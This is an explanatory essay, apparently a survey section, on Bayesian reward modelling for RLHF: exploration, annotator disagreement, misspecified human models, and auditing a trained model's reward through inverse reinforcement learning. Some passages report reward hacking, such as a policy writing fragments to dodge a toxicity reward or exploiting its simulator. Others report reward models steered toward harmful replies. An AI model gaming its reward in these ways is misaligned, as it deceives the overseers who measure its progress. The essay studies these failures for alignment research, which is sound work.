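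The gap between the offline and online rows can't be attributed to fresh replies alone, because the online algorithms also use the nudge and train the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen replies, whereas the offline version uses random pairs. Periodic RLHF can't show how much of the gap at 20,000 choices comes from fresh replies, because it is the same as offline RLHF until it first retrains its policy, at 25,600 choices.

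Even the last two rows differ in more than the choice of pair. Information-directed exploration replaces the reward model's linear final layer with a small network, though Asghari and colleagues found that this change didn't help the other algorithms. More seriously, a simpler rule might have picked equally useful pairs. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." had the lowest variance, and the pair "positive" and "Neutral." had the highest. Random selection wastes some comparisons on replies that mean the same thing, and a program that measured differences in meaning could avoid this without a posterior.

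*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that prompts and replies with high disagreement may simply be longer or harder. It proposes a control group with the same distribution of initial scores, chosen without regard to disagreement. Such a control would show how much of the gain in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* depends on the epistemic network.

The simulator is another limitation. It supplied both the training choices and the final win rates, so a policy that learned to exploit its mistakes would have appeared to improve. It also applies the same formula to every pair, while people may find the pairs that a reward model is uncertain about confusing or too close to call. With human annotators, collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 would mean pausing training more than 300 times.

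### Choosing comparisons with a Laplace approximation

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, by Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, draws posterior samples from the final-layer Laplace approximation described earlier, so it needs no ensemble. The first reply is the candidate that scores highest under a posterior sample. The program chooses the second reply by combining a score that favours strong candidates with one that favours candidates whose chance of beating the first reply is most uncertain. A coefficient $\alpha$ sets the balance, from 0 for uncertainty alone to 1 for strength alone.

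The language-model experiment was small. The policy and the reward model both came from Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, and an existing preference model, PairRM, was used in place of human annotators. The table shows how often the reward models predicted the preferred reply in new pairs. The first column of results averages three runs, and the second comes from a single run.

| Selection rule | 1,400 comparisons | 3,500 comparisons |
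|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| $\alpha=0$ (uncertainty only) | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| $\alpha=0.2$ | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| $\alpha=0.8$ | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| $\alpha=1$ (strength only) | 59.3% | 63.5% |

Every version beat random selection, but all the accuracies are low. The random baseline also got worse with more data, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs by chance. The posterior covers only the final layer's weights, about 512 of the roughly six million that training adjusted.

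With 3,500 comparisons, choosing the rival by uncertainty alone gave the worst result of the five settings, and choosing it by strength alone gave the best. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration becomes less useful as the reward model improves. Infomax similarly fell behind in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments. The high-variance rule in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* may have avoided this because its sixteen candidates came from a policy that kept improving, so even the most uncertain pairs increasingly consisted of good replies.

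## What if people disagree, or the model of their choices is wrong?

Collecting more comparisons narrows the posterior even when none of the candidate reward functions is right. Suppose there are only two candidates. One puts reply A ahead of reply B by a gap of 1 and predicts that A will win 73% of comparisons. The other puts B ahead by the same gap and predicts 27%. A actually wins 55%. As in the earlier example with accuracy and length, each verdict changes the odds by a factor of $e$, so after 55 wins and 45 losses for A, the odds are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1, in favour of the first candidate. The true gap is 0.2, so the posterior puts almost all its probability on a gap five times too large.

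This happens because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another. If $p^*$ gives the true frequencies of the verdicts and $p_r$ the frequencies that reward function $r$ predicts, the odds after $n$ comparisons are roughly

$$
\frac{p(r_1\mid D)}{p(r_2\mid D)}\approx\frac{p(r_1)}{p(r_2)}\exp\Big(n\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\|\,p_{r_2})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\|\,p_{r_1})\big]\Big).
$$

The exponent grows in proportion to $n$, so the candidate whose predictions are closest to the truth ends up with nearly all the probability, even if its predictions are poor.

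Allowing every possible gap would fix this example, but it doesn't help when people want different things. Suppose half of all annotators prefer A by a gap of 2 and the other half prefer B by the same gap. Each annotator picks their favourite 88% of the time, and the verdicts split evenly. With a standard normal prior on the gap, the posterior has a mean of zero, and its standard deviation falls from 0.20 after 100 verdicts to 0.02 after 10,000, even though every annotator has a gap of 2 in one direction or the other.

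A gap of zero correctly predicts that new people will choose A half the time, but it doesn't describe any one person. A policy trained on it will give every user the reply they like less in about half of their conversations. An uncertainty penalty won't help, because the standard deviation is tiny. For the same reason, a program that picks informative questions won't ask about this pair again.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

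*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information hidden context. The term covers anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, what instructions they received, or a lapse of attention. They proved that a single reward fitted to data with hidden context ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a model that can give each reply any score, and a small penalty on large scores.

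For example, suppose 60% of annotators rank three replies A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons. B beats A in 40% of comparisons and C in all of them, so B has the higher average win rate and gets the higher reward. If C were removed from the dataset, A would get the higher reward. The order of two replies can therefore depend on which other replies the developers included.

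| Reply | Average win rate, honest answers | Average win rate if the 60% claim to prefer C to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 40% |
| C | 20% | 50% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues also conclude from voting theory that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the last column, the larger group gets its favourite to the top this way.

The Borda count can also differ from the average reward across people. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose the mention lowers the reward by one point for 80% of users and raises it by 50 points for the other 20%. It raises the average reward by 9.2 points but loses 80% of comparisons, so training discourages it. The two rankings agree if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every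 reply. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of the average rewards from such comparisons, because the votes don't record how much each person cares. They also warn that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Predicting a distribution of rewards

Their remedy, distributional preference learning (DPL), trains the network to output a range of rewards for each reply. In one version the range is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that reply $a$ beats reply $b$ is

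$$
\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),
$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over a fixed list of reward values.

We can estimate a reply's spread by comparing it with several other replies. A reply that half the annotators love and half hate will win about half its comparisons against both good and bad replies, and only a wide distribution fits that pattern. One evenly split pair is not enough, because the model predicts an even split between any two replies with equal means, whatever their standard deviations.

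Siththaranjan and colleagues state that the spread of a DPL distribution is not epistemic uncertainty. With unlimited data, the posterior for the gap between A and B shrinks to a point, but the DPL distributions stay wide because people still disagree. Only recording the missing context can narrow them. A DPL network may also give a narrow distribution to a reply unlike anything in its training data.

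The researchers tested DPL on a public dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They left out which of the two each annotator had judged, then gave the reward models pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts. The jailbreak rate is how often a model preferred the harmful reply to the safe one. The risk-averse versions score each reply by the first percentile of its score distribution.

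| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, normal | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL, normal, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, list of values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| DPL, list of values, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

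Risk aversion reduced the jailbreak rate considerably with little loss of helpfulness. DPL's mean rewards did worse than the standard model, so the benefit came from using the spread of the rewards. DPL also attributed more of the variation in reward to hidden context when the two kinds of data were mixed. In the normal version, the share was 47%, compared with 11% and 23% for the separate datasets. These tests only scored existing replies, and a policy trained to maximize the first percentile of reward might produce harmful replies with narrow reward distributions.

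### When the model of choice is wrong

Even one person's behaviour can mislead an observer who misunderstands how that person makes decisions. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which mistakes the three standard models of behaviour can tolerate, given unlimited data. One is Boltzmann rationality, the model Ramachandran and Amir used, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. Another is maximum causal entropy, a version of Ziebart and colleagues' model for sequential decisions.

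| Assumed model | Mistakes that leave the optimal policies correct | Mistakes that leave the ranking of all policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Wrong reliability $\kappa$ only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Wrong weight on randomness, and others that are hard to describe simply | Wrong weight on randomness only |

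The Boltzmann model is thus fairly robust for an observer who only needs to know the best behaviour. But none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong assumptions about what actions lead to. Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.7 takes a reward of 6 now over a reward of 10 two steps later, which is worth only 4.9 to them when they choose. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.99 will conclude that the later reward is worth at most 6.1. A patient robot that relies on this conclusion may choose the smaller reward on the person's behalf.

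In these results, any change in the optimal policies counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate expected small errors in the discount factor to have small effects but left the question open. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures how far apart two reward functions are. It removes differences that never affect behaviour, rescales both functions to the same size, and takes half the remaining distance. The result is 0 if the two rank all policies identically and 1 if one is the negative of the other. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild mistakes in the model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward by this measure.

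Comparisons of finished replies involve no discounting, so mistakes about discounting matter more for demonstrations and for agents that act over many steps. Annotators can still misjudge a reply's consequences, such as whether a suggested repair would work.

### Can better models guarantee better rewards?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they first proved a worst-case result. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they constructed a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes, but whose true reward is far from the one the observer infers.

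The construction relies on narrow spikes in probability density. In the example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the observer has seen one action. For one extreme value of the reward parameter, the person's probability density is a billion times higher than the observer assumes, but only in a tiny interval around that action. If the interval is $10^{-15}$ wide, it contains only about a millionth of the total probability, so the observer's model barely differs from the true one overall. Yet an observer who knew about the spike would infer the extreme value, and one who didn't could infer something close to the opposite.

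Real people are unlikely to have spikes at exactly the actions that an observer happens to record. Hong and colleagues therefore added a condition, strong log-concavity, which requires the log-probability of each action to curve downwards by at least some amount $c$ as the reward parameters $\theta$ vary. They proved that

$$
\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac2c\,D,
$$

where $\tilde\theta$ are the inferred parameters, $\theta^*$ the true ones, and $D$ the average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the observer's model of it. Improving the model then lowers the bound on the error. Because the error is squared, a hundredfold reduction in $D$ reduces the bound on the distance itself only tenfold.

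The condition excludes some of the hardest cases. In the earlier example where quality and length always rose together, the likelihood had no curvature in the direction that the comparisons didn't test. With Bradley-Terry choices, the likelihood also flattens as the reward gap grows, and at a gap of 5 the curvature is only 0.007. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best and never establish whether the condition usually holds. They add that a small distance between parameters doesn't guarantee similar behaviour, since two rewards close to zero can rank all policies in opposite orders.

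Hong and colleagues' experiments gave some support to their optimism. They simulated people who were impatient, overestimated their control, or were still learning a task, and the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. A network trained to imitate these players stood in for human behaviour. As the observer's model moved from near-perfect play towards this network, the inferred reward became more accurate. However, each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad, whereas a reward for written replies leaves far more room for errors to offset one another.

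### A posterior over one person's reward

If the hidden context is the annotator's identity, a reward model can try to infer what kind of person it is serving. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe each person by a short list of numbers, $z$, that the reward model takes as an extra input. A second network, the encoder, reads several of the person's recorded choices, $D_h$, and outputs a Gaussian distribution $q(z\mid D_h)$. Training maximises

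$$
\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_h)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+,z)-r(x,y^-,z)\big)\Big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big).
$$

The first term rewards correct predictions of that person's choices, and the second keeps the distribution near a prior. When a new user answers a few questions, the encoder estimates their $z$ without retraining.

In the example of two opposed groups, $z$ could separate people who prefer A from people who prefer B. One answer about that pair would shift the odds between the groups by a factor of 7.4, and two matching answers by 55. The encoder's distribution also shows which questions would be most informative about a new user. In a simulated navigation task, choosing questions this way instead of at random halved the number of answers needed for the same performance.

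Rewards for different people can have very different scales, which makes it hard to train one policy for everyone. Poddar and colleagues replaced each reward with the average probability that the person would prefer that option to others in the data. This is the Borda count again, but for one person instead of a mixed population. It keeps every score between 0 and 1 but compresses the strongest preferences.

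For language models, the researchers tested how often the reward model predicted the choices of artificial users. In the Pets data, two users agreed on their favourite and least favourite animals but disagreed about the two in between. In the other datasets, each user judged replies by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty.

| Dataset and base model | Bradley-Terry | DPL | Variational preference learning |
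|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs, GPT-2 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Pets, disputed pairs, GPT-2 | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Two users, GPT-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Two users, Llama-2-7B | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |
| Four users, GPT-2 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

Bradley-Terry scored low with two users because the researchers removed every pair on which the users agreed, so any fixed ranking had to be wrong about one user each time. Real users agree about many replies, and the method's advantage is smaller in the first row, where the data include such pairs. With four users, the method was still wrong in nearly four cases out of ten.

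The method still beat the alternatives when a quarter of a user's answers were flipped. When half were flipped, which leaves no information in the answers, it did only about as well as the Bradley-Terry model. But the users were synthetic, because large datasets of real people's conflicting preferences did not exist, and their answers came from a fixed set of survey questions. The accuracies also test only the centre of the posterior, not its width. The posterior covers uncertainty only about $z$, because the network that turns $z$ into rewards is a single estimate. If the training data contain only two kinds of people, the model may confidently assign a third kind to one of them.

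### Updating from examples in the prompt

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, from February 2026, leaves out the separate description of the user. Its model, ICRM, reads $N$ examples of somebody's choices as part of its input and then scores new replies accordingly. For each reply it outputs a utility $u$ and a confidence $s$. For a pair of replies, these give a Beta distribution, the standard distribution for an unknown probability, with mean $m$ and concentration $k$:

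$$
m=\sigma(u_1-u_2),\qquad k=1+\log(1+e^{s_1})+\log(1+e^{s_2}).
$$

A larger $k$ means a narrower distribution. Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the recorded choice and penalizes the KL divergence from a uniform prior, with weight $\lambda/N$.

This is a posterior over how often one reply would beat another, not over reward functions. It contains no information about whether a mistake on one pair would imply a mistake on another, and both Thompson sampling and an audit of a whole policy need that information.

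The distribution's width is also largely built into the loss. The paper proves that, for a pair whose recorded winner is fixed, the loss is lowest when $k=2+N/\lambda$. The same algebra gives the same $k$ when annotators split over the pair. Bayes' rule would give this width after $N/\lambda$ direct verdicts. With the paper's preferred $\lambda$ of 0.1, sixteen examples about other prompts therefore narrow the distribution as much as 160 verdicts on the pair would, even if the examples are irrelevant to it. A trained network will only approximate this optimum, but nothing in the loss pushes it towards wider distributions when the examples are uninformative.

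The paper also presents the theorem as a guarantee against over-optimisation. The theorem does keep predicted probabilities below 100%, but a bad reply can still receive the highest score.

The model adapts to its examples. On RM-Bench, its average accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, about the same as the 70.2% of a fixed Bradley-Terry model. Its advantage is that it can follow standards that differ from its training data. When the examples favoured the more harmful or dishonest reply, it chose that reply up to 89% of the time. This flexibility is a risk if users can supply the examples.

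Another test reversed the preferences in some of the examples and checked whether the model's choices matched the reversed preference on the same share of new pairs. With 64 examples, the two shares differed by 7.6 percentage points on average. In a separate comparison with 32 examples, the error was 10 points with the KL penalty and 25 without it.

Whether a model should match the share depends on why the examples conflict. If 30% of one person's choices are slips, the best guess on nearly every new pair is to side with the other 70%. Poddar and colleagues treated flipped answers as errors to overcome, while in this test they count as part of the preference to reproduce. The labels look the same in both cases, so the researchers had to decide whether the flipped answers were errors or part of the preference, as in the older problem of telling goals from irrationality.

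A small model trained on mathematics with ICRM as the reward solved 53.8% of the problems in the MATH500 test, compared with 51.4% when trained with a Bradley-Terry reward and 50.4% when trained by checking answers directly. With 500 problems, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The reward was the utility multiplied by a function of the confidence, so the ranking of replies can depend on the utilities' arbitrary zero point. If two replies have utilities of 2 and 1 and multipliers of 1 and 1.5, the first scores higher, 2 to 1.5. Adding 3 to both utilities changes no predicted choice, but the second reply then scores higher, 6 to 5.

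### What richer models need

A natural reply to all these problems is to use a more realistic model of people. Simulations in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) offer some support for this. Assuming Boltzmann rationality when people were irrational in some other way made the inferred rewards much worse. Modeling the right type of irrationality was often enough to do much better, even with the wrong parameters. For example, an observer who knows that a driver is short-sighted may infer the driver's rewards much better, even if the observer is wrong about how short-sighted the driver is.

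Somebody still has to know the type, and ordinary preference data rarely reveal it. If each person judges a pair once, an even split between two opposed groups looks exactly like universal indifference, however many people take part. If each person judges it twice and their errors are independent, members of opposed groups will repeat their verdict 79% of the time, compared with 50% for indifferent people. Asking roughly 17 people twice would then typically give odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct explanation. In practice people remember their answers, so researchers would need to ask each person several related questions and record who answered them.

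Richer models need more data. One well-chosen question is enough to tell two groups apart, but measuring ten independent differences in taste takes at least ten questions, and each added trait must also be identified from the population data. Richer models are therefore most convincing where developers already know what is missing and can easily record it, such as the annotator's identity or instructions.

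They help much less with mistakes that everyone makes, such as overrating a confident tone, because $z$ can capture only differences between people. Finding such a mistake takes other evidence, such as whether the confident answers were true.

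## Can a reward posterior show what a trained language model is optimising?

Every reply a language model writes is a choice among possible replies, so an auditor can apply inverse reinforcement learning to a trained model, as to a person, to find a reward function that explains its behaviour. A reliable method would help developers, because training can teach a model something other than what they intended. It would also help outsiders, who often don't know what the developers intended.

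### Recovering one reward from a detoxified model

Joselowitz, Jagota and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on models whose training reward they knew. They took two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and trained them with PPO to be less toxic, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover the classifier's judgements from the models' behaviour.

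Joselowitz and colleagues adapted Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which trains a new policy in every round. That would take too long with language models, so they compared only two policies, the model before RLHF and the model after it. They froze the network and trained a linear layer to score the RLHF model's texts above the original model's by a set margin, with a heavier penalty for pairs in the wrong order.

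A well-trained policy makes few mistakes, so its behaviour provides little evidence of how serious different mistakes would be. In a toy version of the experiment, the true reward was about 0.5 for a text with a non-toxic adjective, −0.5 for one with a toxic adjective, and −0.3 for one with both. Before RLHF, 151 of the model's 500 adjectives were toxic. Afterwards none were, so the trained model's outputs contained no evidence that a toxic adjective alone was worse than a toxic and a non-toxic adjective together.

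For the Pythia models, a later version of the paper gives the recovered rewards' accuracy at separating toxic from non-toxic sentences as 84% and 89%. Its appendix implies lower figures. The smaller model's reward recognised 99.2% of the non-toxic test sentences but only 50% of the toxic ones, an average of 74.6%, and the same calculation gives 84.6% for the larger model. The larger model's reward also agreed with the original classifier on only 72% of test sentences. A rule that called every sentence non-toxic would have agreed on 64%. (Agreement depends on where the reward's cutoff lies, and comparisons leave its zero point undetermined, so a better cutoff might raise the 72%.)

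The paper is also unclear about which texts the reward was trained on. One passage describes outputs from the two policies, and another describes 1,500 sentences from a public toxicity dataset, already labelled toxic or non-toxic. A reward trained on those labels would be a new toxicity classifier, with no information about the model's objective. The policies' outputs probably did matter, because the method failed on models that RLHF had barely changed.

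Joselowitz and colleagues then used the recovered rewards to retrain the original models. The table shows how often the models wrote toxic continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, averaged over 15 runs.

| Training | 70M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| RLHF with the true reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| RLHF with the recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| RLHF with a reward recovered from a poorly trained model | 16.5% | 23.6% |

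For the 70M model, the recovered reward worked as well as the true reward, which had roughly halved toxicity. The 410M result is much weaker evidence because the true reward improved that model by only 1.5 points.

Joselowitz and colleagues also kept the reward from each of 60 passes through training. Eight of the good rewards for the 70M model classified sentences about equally well but scored them differently. Some gave toxic sentences very low scores, while others mainly gave non-toxic sentences high scores. They see this variety as a strength, since a developer could choose among the rewards or average them. But these 60 rewards from one training run aren't samples from a posterior, because nothing ensures that the run produces rewards in proportion to their probability.

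### The Alignment Auditor

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, replaced the single reward with a posterior. Several of them had also worked on *Insights from the Inverse*. In the version presented at ICLR 2026, Bou and colleagues describe their method as a practical toolkit for auditors, safety teams and regulators. It works as follows:

1. Take a base model and a version of it that RLHF has made less toxic. Give both the same prompt, and collect a continuation of about 20 tokens from each.
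2. Record the tuned model's text as the winner. No person or classifier judges the pair.
3. Describe each text by the average of a language model's internal states, $\phi$, and rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 in the training data.
4. Assume a linear reward, $\theta\cdot\phi$, with Bradley-Terry choices and a normal prior centred on zero. Use variational inference to fit a Gaussian posterior that gives every weight its own mean and variance but ignores correlations between weights.
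5. Split the pairs into five equal rounds, and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.
6. Check whether the posterior is more uncertain about unusual texts.
7. Train the base model with PPO, using the posterior mean as the reward, and compare the result with training on the true reward.

The main experiments used six models with between 70 million and about one billion parameters, and an appendix added Llama-3.1-8B. A toxicity classifier again supplied the true reward. RLHF reduced the share of toxic continuations on a fixed set of high-risk prompts from between 12% and 26% to 2% or less for most of these models.

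### Why a text's origin can serve as a label

Treating the tuned model's text as the winner may seem arbitrary, since its text will sometimes be the worse of the two. There is a good mathematical reason for it, though. Let $\pi_E$ be the tuned model and $\pi_B$ the base model. If each of them wrote one of the texts $a$ and $b$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the tuned model wrote $a$:

$$
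\frac{\pi_E(a)\,\pi_B(b)}{\pi_E(a)\,\pi_B(b)+\pi_E(b)\,\pi_B(a)}
=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_E(a)}{\pi_B(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_E(b)}{\pi_B(b)}\right).
$$

This is exactly the Bradley-Terry model, with $\log(\pi_E/\pi_B)$ as the reward. If RLHF found the best policy for a reward $r$ with a KL penalty, and the base model was the reference policy, then this log-ratio equals $r/\beta$ plus a constant for each prompt, as in direct preference optimisation. With unlimited pairs and a flexible enough reward function, we could then recover $r$ from knowing which model wrote each text, up to scale and a constant for each prompt.

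An auditor who has both models can compute the log-ratio of their probabilities for any text without fitting anything. Fitting a linear reward is useful mainly if the result is easier to interpret, or if the auditor can collect a model's outputs but not its probabilities.

The derivation also shows that the reward describes every difference between the two models' outputs. If RLHF made a model blander or more repetitive as well as less toxic, the fitted reward will also favour bland or repetitive text. An auditor may want to know about those changes, but they might be unrewarded side effects of training.

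### How well does the inferred reward predict?

The table gives the main results for two Llama models. For helpfulness, a publicly available reward model replaced the toxicity classifier. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good text scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Measure | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
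| Pairs ranked correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| AUC for single texts | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Brier score for pairs | 0.053 | 0.056 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| Log-determinant of the posterior | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

When both models would write much the same text, nobody can tell which one wrote it, so even the exact log-ratio would rank some pairs wrongly. The paper doesn't report the accuracy that the exact log-ratio would reach. The method's 75% could be close to that limit or far below it, and it doesn't mean that the method recovered three-quarters of the objective.

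Toxicity alone probably can't account for the figure. Suppose 26% of the pairs contain a toxic text from the base model, the highest share on the high-risk prompts. A reward that ranked all of those correctly and ranked the rest at random would be right 63% of the time. Unless a much larger share of the audit's pairs contained toxic text, the reward must also respond to something else, such as milder rudeness or a change of style. The AUC of 0.83 shows that it tracks toxicity, but an auditor would most need to identify the other differences.

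Bou and colleagues describe the predictions as well calibrated, but the Brier scores they report are too low for the accuracies. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A pair ranked in the wrong order has a squared difference of at least 0.25, because the correct text was given a probability below one half. With 24.8% of pairs in the wrong order, the score can't be lower than 0.062, yet they report 0.053. All four scores in the table are below the minimum for their accuracy. Bou and colleagues mention adjusting the probabilities before measuring calibration, which could explain the mismatch if the adjustment moved predictions across 50%. The scores would then describe the adjusted predictions, not the posterior.

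The reported entropies are another reason for doubt. By the third round, the median entropy of the pairwise predictions was close to zero, so the model gave one option a probability close to 1 in at least half of the pairs. If those probabilities were well calibrated, nearly all the errors were in the other half, where the reward did little better than chance.

### What five rounds of updating can add

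To measure how far the posterior had narrowed, Bou and colleagues used the log-determinant of its covariance matrix, which falls as the posterior's volume shrinks. For the 1B model, it was −196 with single-round inference and −897 after five rounds. They conclude that sequential updates "effectively eliminate non-identifiability". But Bayes' rule gives

$$
p(\theta\mid D_1,\dots,D_5)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\,p(D_1\mid\theta)\cdots p(D_5\mid\theta),
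$$

and the product is the same whether the auditor multiplies the five likelihoods at once or one at a time. If both posteriors used the same pairs, exact inference would have made them identical. The difference must come from the amount of data or from the approximation.

The paper doesn't state how many pairs the single-round posterior used, but we can estimate the share from the two log-determinants. When a posterior has no correlations, its log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. Llama-3.2-1B's internal states have 2,048 numbers, so with one weight for each, the single-round value of −196 corresponds to a typical variance of 0.91, and −897 corresponds to 0.65. Each batch of data adds to a weight's precision, the inverse of its variance. If the prior variance was 1, the single round raised the precision from 1 to 1.10. Five such rounds would raise it to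 about 1.50, giving a log-determinant of about −830. This is close enough to −897 to suggest that the single-round posterior used only a fifth of the pairs.

The accuracies fit this explanation less well. Bou and colleagues report that accuracy rose from round to round, but the single-round posterior ranked 76.0% of pairs correctly, slightly more than the 75.2% after five rounds. If the single-round posterior did use all the pairs, the approximation caused the gap. Discarding correlations after every round can give a different result from discarding them once, and the variances also depend on the estimated reward gaps, which change between rounds. Neither explanation gives a reason to think that dividing the data reduced the ambiguity.

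The large change in the log-determinant also corresponds to a modest drop in uncertainty about each weight. The typical standard deviation fell by 16%, from 0.95 to 0.80. If the prior variance was 1, about two-thirds of it remained at the end.

The log-determinant is misleading in the same way when comparing model sizes. It is lower for the 8B model than for the 1B model, which the paper presents as a sign of a more identifiable reward, but it is lower only because the 8B model's reward has twice as many weights. There are 4,096 of them, one for each number in the model's internal state, so a log-determinant of −1,285 corresponds to a typical variance of 0.73 per weight. The 1B model's typical variance is 0.65, so the larger model's posterior is typically wider per weight.

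### A narrow posterior can leave the ambiguity untouched

The log-determinant can fall a lot without the data resolving an ambiguity. In the earlier example with two features, the comparisons constrained the sum of the weights on quality and length but not their difference. The next table compares the Laplace approximation for that example with one that ignores correlations, as *The Alignment Auditor* does. In both cases, annotators choose the better, longer reply 80% of the time.

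| Comparisons | S.d. of difference, with correlations | Log-determinant, with correlations | S.d. of difference, without correlations | Log-determinant, without correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.41 | −1.6 | 0.83 | −2.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.41 | −5.8 | 0.11 | −10.2 |

With correlations, the log-determinant keeps falling because the comparisons determine the sum of the weights more and more precisely. The difference between the weights remains as uncertain as ever, but the log-determinant measures only total volume, which can shrink even when nothing has been learned about one combination of weights.

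An approximation that ignores correlations between the weights makes the problem worse. It can represent a well-determined sum only by making both weights precise, which makes their difference look precise too. After 1,000 comparisons, the reward for the very long reply of average quality should have a standard deviation of 2.12, but this approximation would give 0.24. An auditor would then wrongly conclude that the data had settled how much length matters.

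A language model's internal features are often correlated, so a pair of models that differ in toxicity may also differ in style. A better check would identify the combinations of weights that remain most uncertain in a posterior that includes correlations between them, then find pairs of texts that differ in those combinations.

### Uncertainty and unfamiliar texts

Bou and colleagues also found that the variance of a text's reward had a correlation of 0.989 with the text's distance from the training data, and they took this as confirmation that the reward model knows when it is uncertain. The correlation follows largely from the algebra. For a linear reward without correlations between the weights,

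$$
\mathrm{Var}[r]=\sum_j \sigma_j^2\,\phi_j^2 ,
$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the posterior variance of weight $j$. Step 3 shifted every feature to have a mean of zero, so $\sum_j\phi_j^2$ is the squared distance from the average training text. Under the prior, all the $\sigma_j^2$ are equal and the variance is exactly proportional to that squared distance, before the audit has used a single pair. The paper used the Mahalanobis distance, which also takes account of how the features vary together, so the match need not be exact. But a high correlation was likely whether or not the posterior had learned anything.

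A second test compared how well each signal picked out texts whose prompts had irrelevant keywords inserted. The share of texts with keywords varied from 20% to 50%.

| Signal | AUC for finding the marked texts |
|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier's output | 0.56–0.58 |
| Posterior mean reward | 0.63–0.71 |
| Variance of the reward | 0.86–0.88 |

The variance clearly did best, but the toxicity classifier is a weak baseline. An irrelevant keyword doesn't make a text toxic, so a good classifier should ignore it. Distance from the training data is a more useful comparison, because it is closely related to variance here and requires no reward function. If distance alone also reached 0.87, the test would show only that texts with strange keywords are unlike the training data.

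High variance on marked texts also doesn't support the paper's claim that the method can expose shortcuts, which are superficial features that the reward model has learned to rely on. If the tuned model began most of its texts with the same polite phrase, that phrase would distinguish winners from losers throughout the training pairs. The reward model would learn a precise positive weight for it, and texts containing it would be familiar, so their variance would be low. Bou and colleagues themselves expect a reward model to be overconfident about a shortcut it has learned, so looking for high variance would miss the most important shortcuts.

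### Training a policy on the inferred reward

The final stage of the audit used the posterior mean as the reward for PPO. The mean from the first round of pairs led to obvious reward hacking. The policy avoided toxic words by writing fragments, and its whole continuation of one prompt was "Edit. And". With the means from rounds two to five, the policies wrote fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as with the true reward. The researchers repeated the training five times, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

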